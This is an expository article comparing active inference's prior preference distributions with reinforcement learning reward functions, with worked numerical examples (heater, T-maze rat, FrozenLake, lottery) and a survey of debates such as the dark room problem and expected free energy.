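# Preferences as prior beliefs in active inference, compared with reward functions

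## What does active inference put in place of a reward function?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators have developed since the 2000s, first for the brain and later for living things in general. It rests on Friston's free energy principle, which holds that organisms persist by keeping their sensory experience close to what a model of the world predicts. In active inference, an agent has a probability distribution over what it expects to encounter and acts to make those expectations come true, whereas in most of economics, control engineering and machine learning, it has a number to maximise. Some writers on AI alignment have asked whether such a distribution would be a better way than a reward for designers to specify what an AI system should pursue.

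### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, starts with a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number. The agent looks for a policy (in this field, a rule for choosing actions based on the state) that maximizes the expected total of those numbers.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. If it takes the left door, it reaches a charging dock (reward 10) with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it slips and falls down a stairwell (reward −20). The right door always leads to a workshop (reward 3). The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 for going left and 3 for going right, so the best policy is to go left.

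The corridor itself has a reward of 0 and yet a value of 4, because the value of a state also counts what it leads to. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, write the value function in the form that the mathematician Richard Bellman made standard:

V(x) = max over a of { r(x) + Σ T(x′|x, a) V(x′) }

The value of state x is the reward there plus the values of the states that may follow, each weighted by its probability T under the best action a. For the corridor, that is 0 + 4. Solving the equation takes one line here, but in a large problem it takes most of the computation.

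### Two ways to remove a mismatch

Active inference starts from a generative model, which is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations and, in most versions, how actions change those states. The model includes priors, the probabilities that the agent assigns to states before it sees any evidence.

Suppose an agent can feel the air but cannot see whether the heater is on. Its prior probability that the heater is on is 0.9. Under its model, cold air has a probability of 0.1 if the heater is on and 0.8 if it is off. The overall probability of cold air is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, here −ln 0.17 = 1.77. An observation can have high surprisal without the agent feeling surprised.

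To compute surprisal exactly, an agent must add up every hidden state that might lie behind an observation. There are two in this example and far too many in real life. The agent therefore works with variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprisal. If Q(x) is its current belief about the hidden states and o is what it observes, then

F = KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x|o)] − ln P(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The first is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are the same. Here it measures how far the agent's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. (An equivalent form, the average of ln Q(x) − ln P(o, x) under Q, needs only the belief and the model, which is why the agent can compute it.)

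Now the air turns cold, an observation with surprisal 1.77. If the agent still assigns probability 0.9 to the heater being on, the divergence is 0.32 and the free energy is 0.32 + 1.77 = 2.09. Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 0.53, and revising the belief to that figure lowers free energy to 1.77. No further change in belief can lower it. But if the agent switches the heater on and the air warms up, the new observation has probability 0.83 and surprisal 0.19.

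Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, takes the core of the theory to be two ways of resolving a mismatch between belief and observation: changing the belief or acting to change the world. Someone who takes a frog for an apple changes that belief after a closer look, while someone in an overheated room can open a window.

Warm air was the goal only because of the agent's prior. An agent with the opposite prior, 0.9 on the heater being off, would expect cold air (surprisal 0.31) more than warm air (1.31) and would switch a working heater off.

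### Two simulations without reward

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to show that an agent could manage without reward. The generative model of their first agent was a Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solutions loop around two centres without repeating. The agent expected to follow this path, but its surroundings would not move it along the path, because without action or outside forces its states decayed to zero.

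When the agent sensed that it was not moving as predicted, it could have concluded that it was at rest, but the precision of its expectations prevented this. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a precise expectation is a confident one. In the simulation, the logarithm of this precision was 16, giving a standard deviation of 0.00034, which is tiny beside the movements that the agent predicted. In the simplest case, where the expectation and the evidence are each described by a single bell curve, Bayes' rule weights each by its precision. An expectation with a log-precision of 16 then carries about 3,000 times the weight of evidence from a sensor with a log-precision of 8, so the belief shifts by roughly a three-thousandth of the gap between expectation and evidence. Nearly all of the error remains, and only action can remove it. The simulated agent pushed itself around the Lorenz path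 and kept to it despite an outside force. With action switched off, the same force left it drifting around its resting point.

The second demonstration used the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park high on one slope, but its engine is too weak to climb it directly. The car must first back up the opposite slope, away from the goal, and use the momentum from rolling back down.

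The agent acquired its expectations through training. The researchers chose a desired distribution of states, centred on the parking place, and added forces to the valley, tuning them until a passive car's states would roughly match that distribution. They then put an untrained agent, unable to act, into this modified valley. Over 16 trials, random pushes moved the car around, the added forces brought it back to the parking place, and the agent learned by perception alone that this was how the car moved. The researchers then removed the added forces, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The agent still expected the car to roll backwards and then up to the parking place, so it used the engine to produce that motion. It reached the parking place and held the car there, even in a simulated wind.

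The authors also lowered the precision of these learned expectations step by step. The car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then moved around at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped working against gravity. In this scheme, the strength of a goal and the confidence of a belief are the same parameter.

The agent had no reward function and solved no Bellman equation, but Friston and colleagues gave it the correct form of the equations of motion, leaving only the parameters to learn. They had also worked out the forces that solve the task. They anticipate the objection that they did the hard work in advance, and answer that the agent only had to learn to perceive: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". That seems fair as a claim about the agent, but whoever builds one still has to specify the desired distribution, which takes the place of the reward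 function.

### Is value a circular idea?

In 2012 Friston, Adams and Montague argued that explaining behaviour by value is circular, because optimal behaviour is defined as whatever maximises value, and value is defined as the quantity that optimal behaviour maximises. These definitions don't explain where the value function came from. As an example, they suggested that a reader's decision to read their paper would be hard to derive from any reward function.

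One proposal is to absorb cost functions (a cost is a negative reward) into prior beliefs about future states. An agent that believes it will pass through low-cost states finds high-cost states surprising and acts to avoid them. For the mountain car, this made the rigged valley unnecessary. The model divided position and velocity into 1,024 discrete states and allowed five levels of push. The goal was specified in a single term, a prior belief that after 16 steps the agent would be at the parking place with zero velocity. The agent then inferred which states and pushes were likely to come between its starting point and the parking place, including the first retreat up the other slope.

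Active inference theorists attribute such priors to slower processes, learning over a lifetime and natural selection over generations, which favour models that make an organism's sensations probable. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) argue that surprise does not have to be learned because it defines the agent. For example, being out of water is surprising for a fish.

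Replacing rewards with prior beliefs probably does not remove the circularity. The charge of circularity has little force against an engineer, who writes the reward function before the agent acts, and more against a biologist who infers an animal's values from its behaviour and then uses those values to explain the behaviour. But a biologist can infer prior beliefs from behaviour just as easily, and critics have made this objection to active inference.

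### The dark room

Without suitable priors, an agent that minimises surprise favours only predictable outcomes. In the formal treatment in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), free energy for an agent without preferences is lowest wherever its model fits the world, and only preferences draw the agent towards some outcomes over others. Such an agent should find a dark, silent room, the most predictable place of all, and stay there, but animals don't do this.

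Friston gives his fullest reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), where he argues that surprise exists only relative to a model. The relevant quantity is therefore H(s|m), the average surprisal of sensations under the agent's model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the sensations taken by themselves. A dark room lowers H(s), but it lowers H(s|m) only for an agent whose model predicts darkness, as is the case for some cave-dwelling animals. A creature that expects light and company would find the room surprising.

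Christopher Thornton, who plays the information theorist in the dialogue, objects that this makes the theory true by definition, since a suitable model can make any behaviour count as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, each with a pink blob in view and its own way of assigning probabilities. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the last recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston admits that the theory is a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, and answers that selection would leave only the robot whose model suits its surroundings.

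Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger will not drive the agent out, because growing hunger is easy to predict, a point they borrow from the philosopher Colin Klein. If thirst does clash with a prediction, they add, revising the prediction may well be easier than finding water. They compare the appeal to built-in predictions with a claim from a theory built on reward, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky dismissed that claim on the same grounds, as an explanation that would fit anything.

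Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent which minimises free energy over the long run will leave the room to gather information. Later versions of the theory build this idea into a quantity called expected free energy. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, so action has to satisfy them, although in a hunger striker a social expectation can temporarily outrank them. In response, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), imagined a room with a drip and a thermostat to meet every bodily need, and argued that people would still want to leave.

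Friston's reply answers the original objection, as the two heater agents show. But it leaves the priors to explain nearly everything an agent does, much as a reward function would.

### Fixed priors

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that an active inference system would, by default, explore a little and otherwise make its environment more predictable, with no drive towards anything useful for survival. In the literature, that drive comes from "fixed priors", a name Kulveit considers unfortunate. Unlike ordinary priors, they do not change in response to evidence. When body temperature drops, for example, the brain cannot learn to expect a colder body, so the prediction error persists until the person does something to warm up.

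Kulveit guesses that evolution had already equipped simple animals with control systems, working partly through chemicals in the blood, and later connected a general predictive brain to them. The genome has room to specify expectations about food, mating and bodily integrity, and perhaps status, but not a choice of career. Other expectations are learned. Someone who has learned to wear a sweater at ten degrees comes to predict wearing one, and so picks it up on the way out. This conjecture suggests how a few fixed expectations could give rise to many wants.

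### From one distribution to two

Fixed priors still leave a puzzle about ordinary forecasts. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much tonight and asks friends to step in. If action makes predictions come true, this person should act to drink too much.

The trouble comes from using one model both to predict and to represent the goal. In the 2009 simulations, the goal is part of the predictive model because the agent believes the car will go to the parking place. The 2012 scheme represents the goal as a prior over the final state, but that prior is still part of the generative model. Since about 2015, most work has instead used a separate preference distribution, P(o|C), where o stands for outcomes and C for the agent's preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri define a generative model whose beliefs about the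 world include no goal. The agent uses the preference distribution only to score its policies, which in active inference are the sequences of actions it is considering. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) likewise starts from a model that only predicts and then adds preferences to it. However, *Scaling active inference* (2019) still describes goals as prior preferences within the generative model.

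Using two distributions lets the agent in the cold room predict cold air while preferring warm air. If it knows that the heater is off and plans to leave it off, its predictive distribution, Q(o|policy), gives cold air a probability of 0.8. Its preference distribution may give warm air a probability of 0.9. The agent then correctly expects cold air under that plan, but ranks switching the heater on above doing nothing. Similarly, the drinker can expect a bad evening without aiming for one.

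## How does an agent choose actions from a preference distribution?

An agent that keeps its forecasts apart from its preferences needs a way to compare the two. Most active inference models use expected free energy, written G, a score that Friston, Rigoli and colleagues introduced in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). The agent calculates G for each policy it is considering, and a lower value is better. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe G in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) as a forward-looking complement to variational free energy.

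### From belief to action

The agent begins by lowering variational free energy to infer its present state. For each policy it then runs its model forward. The belief about the present gives probabilities for later states, Q(s|policy), and these give probabilities for outcomes, Q(o|policy). The agent scores each forecast with G and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

P(policy) = exp(−γ G(policy)) / Σ exp(−γ G(policy′))

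The sum runs over all policies. The parameter γ is a precision, which represents the agent's confidence in its ranking of the policies. At γ = 0 every policy is equally likely, and at high values the agent almost always takes the one with the lowest score. Modellers often set such a parameter by hand, but in the 2015 scheme the agent infers it. The 2015 paper compares the rises and falls in γ to bursts of dopamine in conditioning experiments.

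The agent then performs the first action of the selected policy, observes the result and starts again. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* that the agent may drop a policy halfway through if a new observation changes the scores.

### Two ways to write G

The first form separates what the agent wants from what it would learn:

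G(policy) = −E[ln P(o|C)] − E[KL[Q(s|o, policy) ‖ Q(s|policy)]]

E is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy. The first average is pragmatic value, the expected log probability of the outcomes under the preference distribution. The log probability acts here as a utility. The second is epistemic value, which is how far the agent expects its belief about hidden states to move once it sees the outcome. Both are subtracted, so increasing either lowers G.

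The second form is

G(policy) = KL[Q(o|policy) ‖ P(o|C)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

The first term is risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the entropy H of observations given the hidden state, averaged over predicted states. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution. Ambiguity is high when an observation would be hard to predict even if the agent knew the hidden state.

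The two forms are equal whenever the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Epistemic value is then the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity, and risk is the negative of the sum of that entropy and the pragmatic value. Substituting one expression into the other cancels the entropy.

Many models define preferences over hidden states instead and measure risk as KL[Q(s|policy) ‖ P(s|C)]. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) explains that this version is an upper bound on the value form. If the agent in the heater example prefers the heater to be on with probability 0.9, its model implies a preference for warm air with probability 0.83. Leaving the heater off then has a risk of 2.30 over states but only 0.95 over outcomes, because the air sometimes feels warm even when the heater is off. The two versions are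 equal when each outcome reveals the state that produced it.

### Food or information

Suppose a rat is in a maze with a left arm and a right arm. One arm gives food with probability 0.9 and a shock with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The rat knows that each arm is equally likely to be the better one. It can also read a cue that always shows the better arm but provides neither food nor shock.

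The designer assigns utilities of 2 to food, 0 to nothing and −2 to a shock. A softmax turns these into preferences of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose natural logarithms are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. The scores below are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Option | Minus pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter either arm, side unknown | 2.143 | 0.368 | 1.450 | 0.325 | 1.775 |
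| Read the cue, side unknown | 2.143 | 0.693 | 1.450 | 0 | 1.450 |
| Enter the correct arm, side known | 0.543 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.325 | 0.543 |

An arm entered blindly brings food half the time and a shock half the time, so its pragmatic value is 0.5 × (−0.143) + 0.5 × (−4.143) = −2.143. The outcome also moves the rat's belief about the food from 0.5 to 0.9 in favour of one side, which is worth 0.368 nats. The cue brings nothing for certain, again −2.143, but settles the question completely, which is worth ln 2 = 0.693. It therefore wins on information alone. (The rat has no preference between the two possible readings of the cue. Giving each its own place in the preference distribution would raise every score by the same amount, which the softmax ignores.)

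With γ = 1, the rat reads the cue with probability 0.41 and enters each arm with probability 0.30. With γ = 4, the probability of reading the cue rises to 0.65. Once the rat knows which side the food is on, the correct arm has the lowest score, 0.543, compared with 2.143 for reading the cue again and 3.743 for the wrong arm, so the rat goes for the food.

Without epistemic value, all three opening moves would tie at 2.143. But a reward maximiser that plans two moves ahead can foresee that it will learn from the cue which arm to enter, so visiting the cue first has an expected utility of 1.6, compared with 0 for entering an arm blindly. *Active inference and learning* (2016) argues that methods based on value functions leave out beliefs about the future, but makes an exception for the "belief MDP", a planning problem in which the state includes the agent's own beliefs.

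Epistemic value similarly encourages an agent to seek information when it has not worked out how it will use it. It also encourages the agent to seek information that has no use. If the rat's model included the colour of a wall in the next room, and two colours were equally likely, a reliable cue to the colour would also score 1.450.

### The T-maze

Friston and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a T-maze. The rat starts in the centre, with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the lower arm. It has two moves and cannot leave a side arm once it enters, so the best course is to visit the cue and then the arm it indicates, which is what the rat does. Friston and colleagues describe the general pattern as maximising epistemic value until there is nothing left to learn, and then maximising pragmatic value.

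*Active inference and learning* used the same maze for longer runs. The side arms were 98% reliable. The utilities were 3 for a reward, −3 for its absence and 0 for everything else, which made a reward about 20 times as probable as a neutral outcome under the preference distribution. In a run of 32 trials, the reward changed sides only at the start. The rat visited the cue first for 20 trials, then became confident of the reward's location and went straight to it. In a run of 64 trials, the reward switched arms halfway through, and the rat went to the wrong arm four times before it returned to the cue.

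Pezzulo and colleagues applied the idea to rats, which sometimes stop at a junction and look both ways before choosing. They modelled the pause as retrieving a memory, an action that takes time but yields information. Their simulated rats paused in early trials, stopped pausing as they learned the maze, and paused again when the reward moved.

Sajid and colleagues separated the two parts of G by running three agents through 50 trials, with no learning between trials. The agent using the whole of G went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The agent using only epistemic value read the cue and then stayed there or went back to the centre. The agent using only expected utility was as likely to wait in the centre as to visit the cue, and after waiting it had to guess. This comparison fairly tests what each term contributes, though the third agent is a weaker baseline than a reward maximiser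 that plans over its beliefs.

A habit can also override the preference distribution. In another run from *Active inference and learning*, the rat could form a habit, a fixed rule from states to actions that becomes more probable each time the rat sees itself following it. The preferences were then changed so that the neutral outcome became the most preferred. When this change came after 16 trials, the rat changed its behaviour at once. When it came at trial 48, the habit already controlled the rat's behaviour, and the rat carried on collecting a reward that it no longer preferred.

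### Hard goals, soft goals and stepping stones

A designer also has to decide how to spread the probability. Torresan and colleagues studied this choice in a three-by-three grid, where agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where their actions led. Each episode had five time steps, enough for four moves. Only six of the 256 possible move sequences succeed, those with two moves down and two to the right in any order.

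A hard preference put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while a soft one spread it across tiles according to their distance from that tile. Some agents kept one preference distribution throughout, and others had a different one for each time step, setting intermediate goals along a route. Combining these options gave four types of agent, and the researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

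All ten agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and intermediate goals, agents took until about episode 17 to learn the task, and some still failed occasionally after that. Without intermediate goals, the success rate rose, fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most later episodes. In this condition, soft preferences scored slightly higher than hard ones, at 15% against 14.2%. These two scores seem to measure the share of time spent on the goal tile. If so, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can be there for only the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each type, such a small gap may be due to chance.

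Agents with intermediate goals explored less. They settled on one route and learned little about the rest of the grid, whereas agents without such goals eventually found all six routes. The paper suggests that the second group would cope better if something blocked a path, but it reports no test of this.

The agents without intermediate goals also mistakenly gave some rarely tried, failing policies a lower risk than successful ones. This happened because the KL divergence penalizes an uncertain forecast less than a confident wrong one. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A confident forecast of the wrong tile has a risk of 4.61. If the agent has no idea where it will end up and spreads its forecast evenly over all nine tiles, the risk is only 1.91.

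Over four moves, a well-known successful route spends three on tiles other than the goal and reaches it on the fourth, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. The unknown policy looks better because its total is 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. Soft preferences reduce this problem, and a hard goal for each step removes it, because the successful route then matches its target every time and totals about 0.3.

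Two features of the agents reduced the effect of this mistake. They also weighed policies by variational free energy, which was high for the unfamiliar ones. And they chose the action with the highest total probability across all the policies recommending it, rather than following the single most probable policy. That action was usually a move down or to the right. The mistake also partly corrects itself, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar policy learns where it leads. The paper describes this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms in G meant for that purpose.

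### Where does the formula come from?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) argues that G differs from variational free energy extended into the future, despite their resemblance. If they were the same, the free energy principle would explain why agents are curious. Variational free energy contains the agent's belief after an observation. Its natural extension averages the same expression over possible future outcomes, using the belief the agent would hold after each one. G uses the belief held before the outcome, and the two quantities differ by exactly the expected information gain. Under the natural extension, the rat's cue loses its advantage. The paper finds that this extension discourages exploration because it penalizes changes in the agent's beliefs.

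So curiosity comes from the way Friston and colleagues defined G. Millidge and colleagues propose a different objective, the divergence between the futures the agent predicts and desires, measured over states and outcomes jointly. This objective keeps an information-gain term and has a simpler rationale. In the commentary *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) had already interpreted the informational terms differently, as the cost of processing information.

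A separate difficulty is that G has several versions. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four: the value form, the form with risk over outcomes, the form with risk over states, and one that favours keeping many states within reach. If G is defined as risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, the other three can be derived from it, provided that the preferences link states to outcomes in the same way as the agent's model. But nobody has given a rigorous reason for starting with that definition. Starting with risk over states has a justification, but then only two of the four versions follow.

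The proviso also rules out many preferences. Even the correct arm shocks the rat one time in ten, so no mixture of states in its model produces more than nine helpings of food per shock. The preferences in the example imply a ratio of about 55 to one. The utilities in *Active inference and learning* are also out of reach, since they imply about 400 rewards per miss and the arms can deliver at most 49. Such agents still work, because the two forms over outcomes agree for any preferences. But no distribution over states matches what these agents prefer, so a designer cannot treat the versions over states and outcomes as interchangeable.

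*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) is the most recent attempt to justify the formula. An older approach, planning as inference, treats the goal as already observed and infers the actions that led to it. This tends to make agents too optimistic, because they also infer that chance events turned out in their favour. It also gives them no reason to seek information. Nuijten and colleagues keep ordinary variational free energy as the objective but add three priors to the model. One favours policies that leave many future states open, another favours states that produce clear observations, and the third favours observations that help the agent learn about its own model. They prove that free energy then equals the average G of the policies, plus a constant and a penalty for departing from the original model.

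In their experiments, agents with these priors sought out information in a T-maze. The method also handled a locked-door grid puzzle too large for existing active inference methods that use explicit tables of probabilities. The proof puts planning and perception under a single objective, which the 2015 scheme did not do. But it probably doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues. The added priors depend on the beliefs the agent is inferring, and they were chosen because they yield G, so the designer is still putting in the curiosity.

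## Is a prior preference a belief, a reward function or both?

A preference distribution has the form of a belief because it gives each outcome a probability, but the agent uses it to score policies, much as a reward maximiser uses rewards. Its relation to reward is mostly a mathematical question with a fairly clear answer, while its relation to belief is still disputed.

### Converting rewards into preferences and back

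A softmax turns any finite utilities over a finite set of outcomes into a preference distribution:

P(o|C) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

Taking the logarithm gives the utilities back, less a constant:

ln P(o|C) = U(o) − ln Σ exp(U(o′))

The last term is the same for every outcome, so it cannot change which policy has the higher expected utility. For the rat in the maze, with utilities of 2, 0 and −2, this term is ln(7.389 + 1 + 0.135) = 2.143, so the log preference for food is 2 − 2.143 = −0.143. Conversely, the logarithm of any preference distribution without zeros can serve as a reward function. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) identifies the incentive value of an outcome with its log prior probability.

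The conversion fails in some extreme cases. An outcome with zero probability under the prior preference would need a utility of minus infinity. If an agent can collect any number of coins and each adds one unit of utility, the sum in the softmax is infinite, so no matching distribution exists.

The scale of the utilities matters more in practice. Doubling the rat's utilities to 4, 0 and −4 raises its preference for food from 0.867 to 0.982. A reward maximiser makes the same choices after the doubling, but an active inference agent may not, because the epistemic part of G does not double. A preference distribution therefore sets how much the goals weigh against information, which a reward function leaves open.

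Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, concede that the distinction between a reward function and a prior preference is "in one sense" false, since either can stand in for the other. They still see a difference in what the agents do with them. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution tries to visit states in proportion to their preferred probabilities. (Some reinforcement learning algorithms, they note, also match distributions.)

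### Three agents on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared the approaches on a small, nine-square version of FrozenLake, a standard test. A frisbee lies on one of two squares and a hole on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or has made 15 moves. Reaching the frisbee scores 100.

The first agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each square by trial and error. The second was a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, with a probabilistic model of the lake and its rewards. The third used active inference, with preferences that the researchers matched to the rewards of the other two. These are average scores for 100 agents of each type over 100 episodes:

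| Reward for frisbee | Reward for hole | Q-learning | Bayesian | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | −100 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

When the frisbee carried a reward, the Bayesian and active inference agents behaved almost identically. When only the hole affected reward, all three agents circled until time ran out. With no rewards at all, the Q-learning agent also circled, while the other two kept exploring and found the frisbee a little under half the time. Finding the hole gave them just as much information, since it revealed the frisbee's location.

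Without reward, the Bayesian agent explored nearly as much as the active inference agent, although Sajid and colleagues present such exploration as a distinctive strength of active inference. The first row therefore mainly shows the difference between agents with a probabilistic model and one without, and is little evidence of how preferences differ from rewards.

The same caution applies to a second test, in which the researchers swapped the frisbee and the hole several times over 500 episodes. The active inference agent averaged 98.9, against 64.4 for the Bayesian agent and 66.1 for the better Q-learning agent. But only the active inference agent's model had an explicit variable for the frisbee's location, so it could infer a swap from one failure, while the others had to unlearn what they knew. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian agent with further design choices might do as well.

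### When does active inference maximise reward?

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give an exact answer, in a paper that appeared in its final form in 2023. They assume a finite number of states, actions and time steps, and an agent that knows the rewards and how its actions change the state. They build its preferences from the reward function R:

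C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers states with higher rewards. If two states have rewards of 3 and 2, β = 1 gives preferences of 0.73 and 0.27, while β = 10 raises the preference for the first state to 0.99995. As β grows without bound, the probability of every state without the highest reward approaches zero.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in that limit, the action sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie and the agent can see the state, it picks the one whose future states have the highest entropy, which they describe as keeping its options open. The main result also holds when the agent cannot see the state, provided it infers the state exactly.

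The best fixed sequence of actions may still be worse than the best behaviour. To satisfy the Bellman equation, an agent must choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. The standard active inference scheme guarantees this only when the agent plans a single step ahead.

Suppose a left door opens onto one of two rooms with equal probability, and the agent sees which one it has entered. In the first room, a red button gives a reward of 10 and a blue button gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. A right door leads to a room where either button gives 6. "Left, then red" and "left, then blue" each give 5 on average, so an agent that compares fixed plans goes right. An agent that plans to choose a button after seeing the room goes left and gets 10 every time. The standard scheme replans after the first move, but by then the agent has already gone right. Seeing the room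 provides ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information, which is too little to outweigh the reward difference of 1 between 5 and 6 once β exceeds 0.69.

A later version called sophisticated inference removes this limitation. It works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will choose the action with the lowest G in each state it might reach. When β is at its limit and inference is exact, this is the same as backward induction, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation, so it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The published algorithm uses approximate inference to save computation, so its performance depends on how good the approximation is.

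### A lottery that no reward function favours

The theorem shows that an active inference agent with sharp enough preferences can behave like a reward maximiser. The reverse is not generally possible, as an example with two outcomes, A and B, shows. Each outcome reveals the state that produced it, so ambiguity is zero and G equals risk. The agent can choose between A for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

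| Preferences for A and B | Option | Expected log preference | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Sure A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Lottery | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | Sure A | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | Lottery | −1.382 | 0.882 |

An agent that maximises expected log preference takes the sure A in both cases. An agent that minimises risk takes the lottery in the first case, because the lottery exactly matches its preference distribution, and takes the sure A in the second.

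Da Costa and colleagues rewrite G for this setting as the expected surprisal of the outcome under the preferences, minus the entropy of the forecast. In the first case, the lottery's expected log preference is 0.277 lower than that of a sure A, but its entropy is 0.500 higher. One can also read the extra entropy as curiosity, since the agent will learn something from the draw but not from a sure A.

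No reward function over outcomes can reproduce this choice. The expected reward of the lottery is an average of the rewards for A and B, so it cannot exceed both. Yet the risk-minimiser ranks the lottery above a sure A and above a sure B, which has a risk of 1.609. A reward would have to depend on the agent's forecast to produce this ranking.

The agent switches to the guaranteed A when its preference for A passes about 0.92. Multiplying the underlying rewards by five changes the preferences from those in the first case to roughly those in the second, so the example agrees with the theorem. But a designer who wrote 0.8 and 0.2 to mean only that A is better than B would get an agent that turns down a guaranteed A.

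Active inference and reinforcement learning aren't neatly separated, either. Da Costa and colleagues call maximum entropy reinforcement learning a close relative of active inference and loosely describe it as minimising risk but not ambiguity. So a preference distribution contains a reward function and adds a scale to it. The remaining difference is how the agent uses the distribution.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees little use in translating rewards into prior beliefs. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he imagines a lizard that learns from reward to seek warmth when cold and shade when hot. One could say that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true, but he finds that this only adds confusion. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that active inference is the more general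 theory, because reinforcement learning is a limiting case of it and the reverse is not true. The lottery example supports Leventov's mathematical claim, but it doesn't show that active inference makes the lizard's behavior easier to understand.

### Wanting without expecting

In December 2024 Byrnes added the more basic objection that people can want something they don't expect and expect something they don't want. He considers this incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

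Philosophers describe the difference between beliefs and desires as direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, while a desire that doesn't match the world gives the person a reason to change the world. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit, has also raised the difficulty in these terms.

Some theorists reject the distinction between desires and beliefs. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), Andy Clark treats desires as webs of prior "beliefs". Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

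Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, show a problem with using a single state as both belief and desire. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent that the hand is at their side and also that it should be on the mug. In the active inference account of movement, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes make the prediction true. For that to work, the brain must give little weight to sensations from the hand. But people monitor a reaching hand and correct its path when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) discusses the same problem and adds that using one state for both rules out believing one outcome most likely while desiring another.

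*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) retells a related case from Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if contrary evidence doesn't revise it. But if the water turns out to be contaminated, the person should revise the prediction at once. One could add an exception for contaminated water, but the list of exceptions would soon become endless.

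Whether these objections succeed depends on the version of the theory. Junker and colleagues distinguish an "optimistic" version, in which an agent predicts good outcomes and acts to make the predictions true, from a "preference" version, in which it scores policies by expected free energy. The 2009 mountain car example uses the optimistic version.

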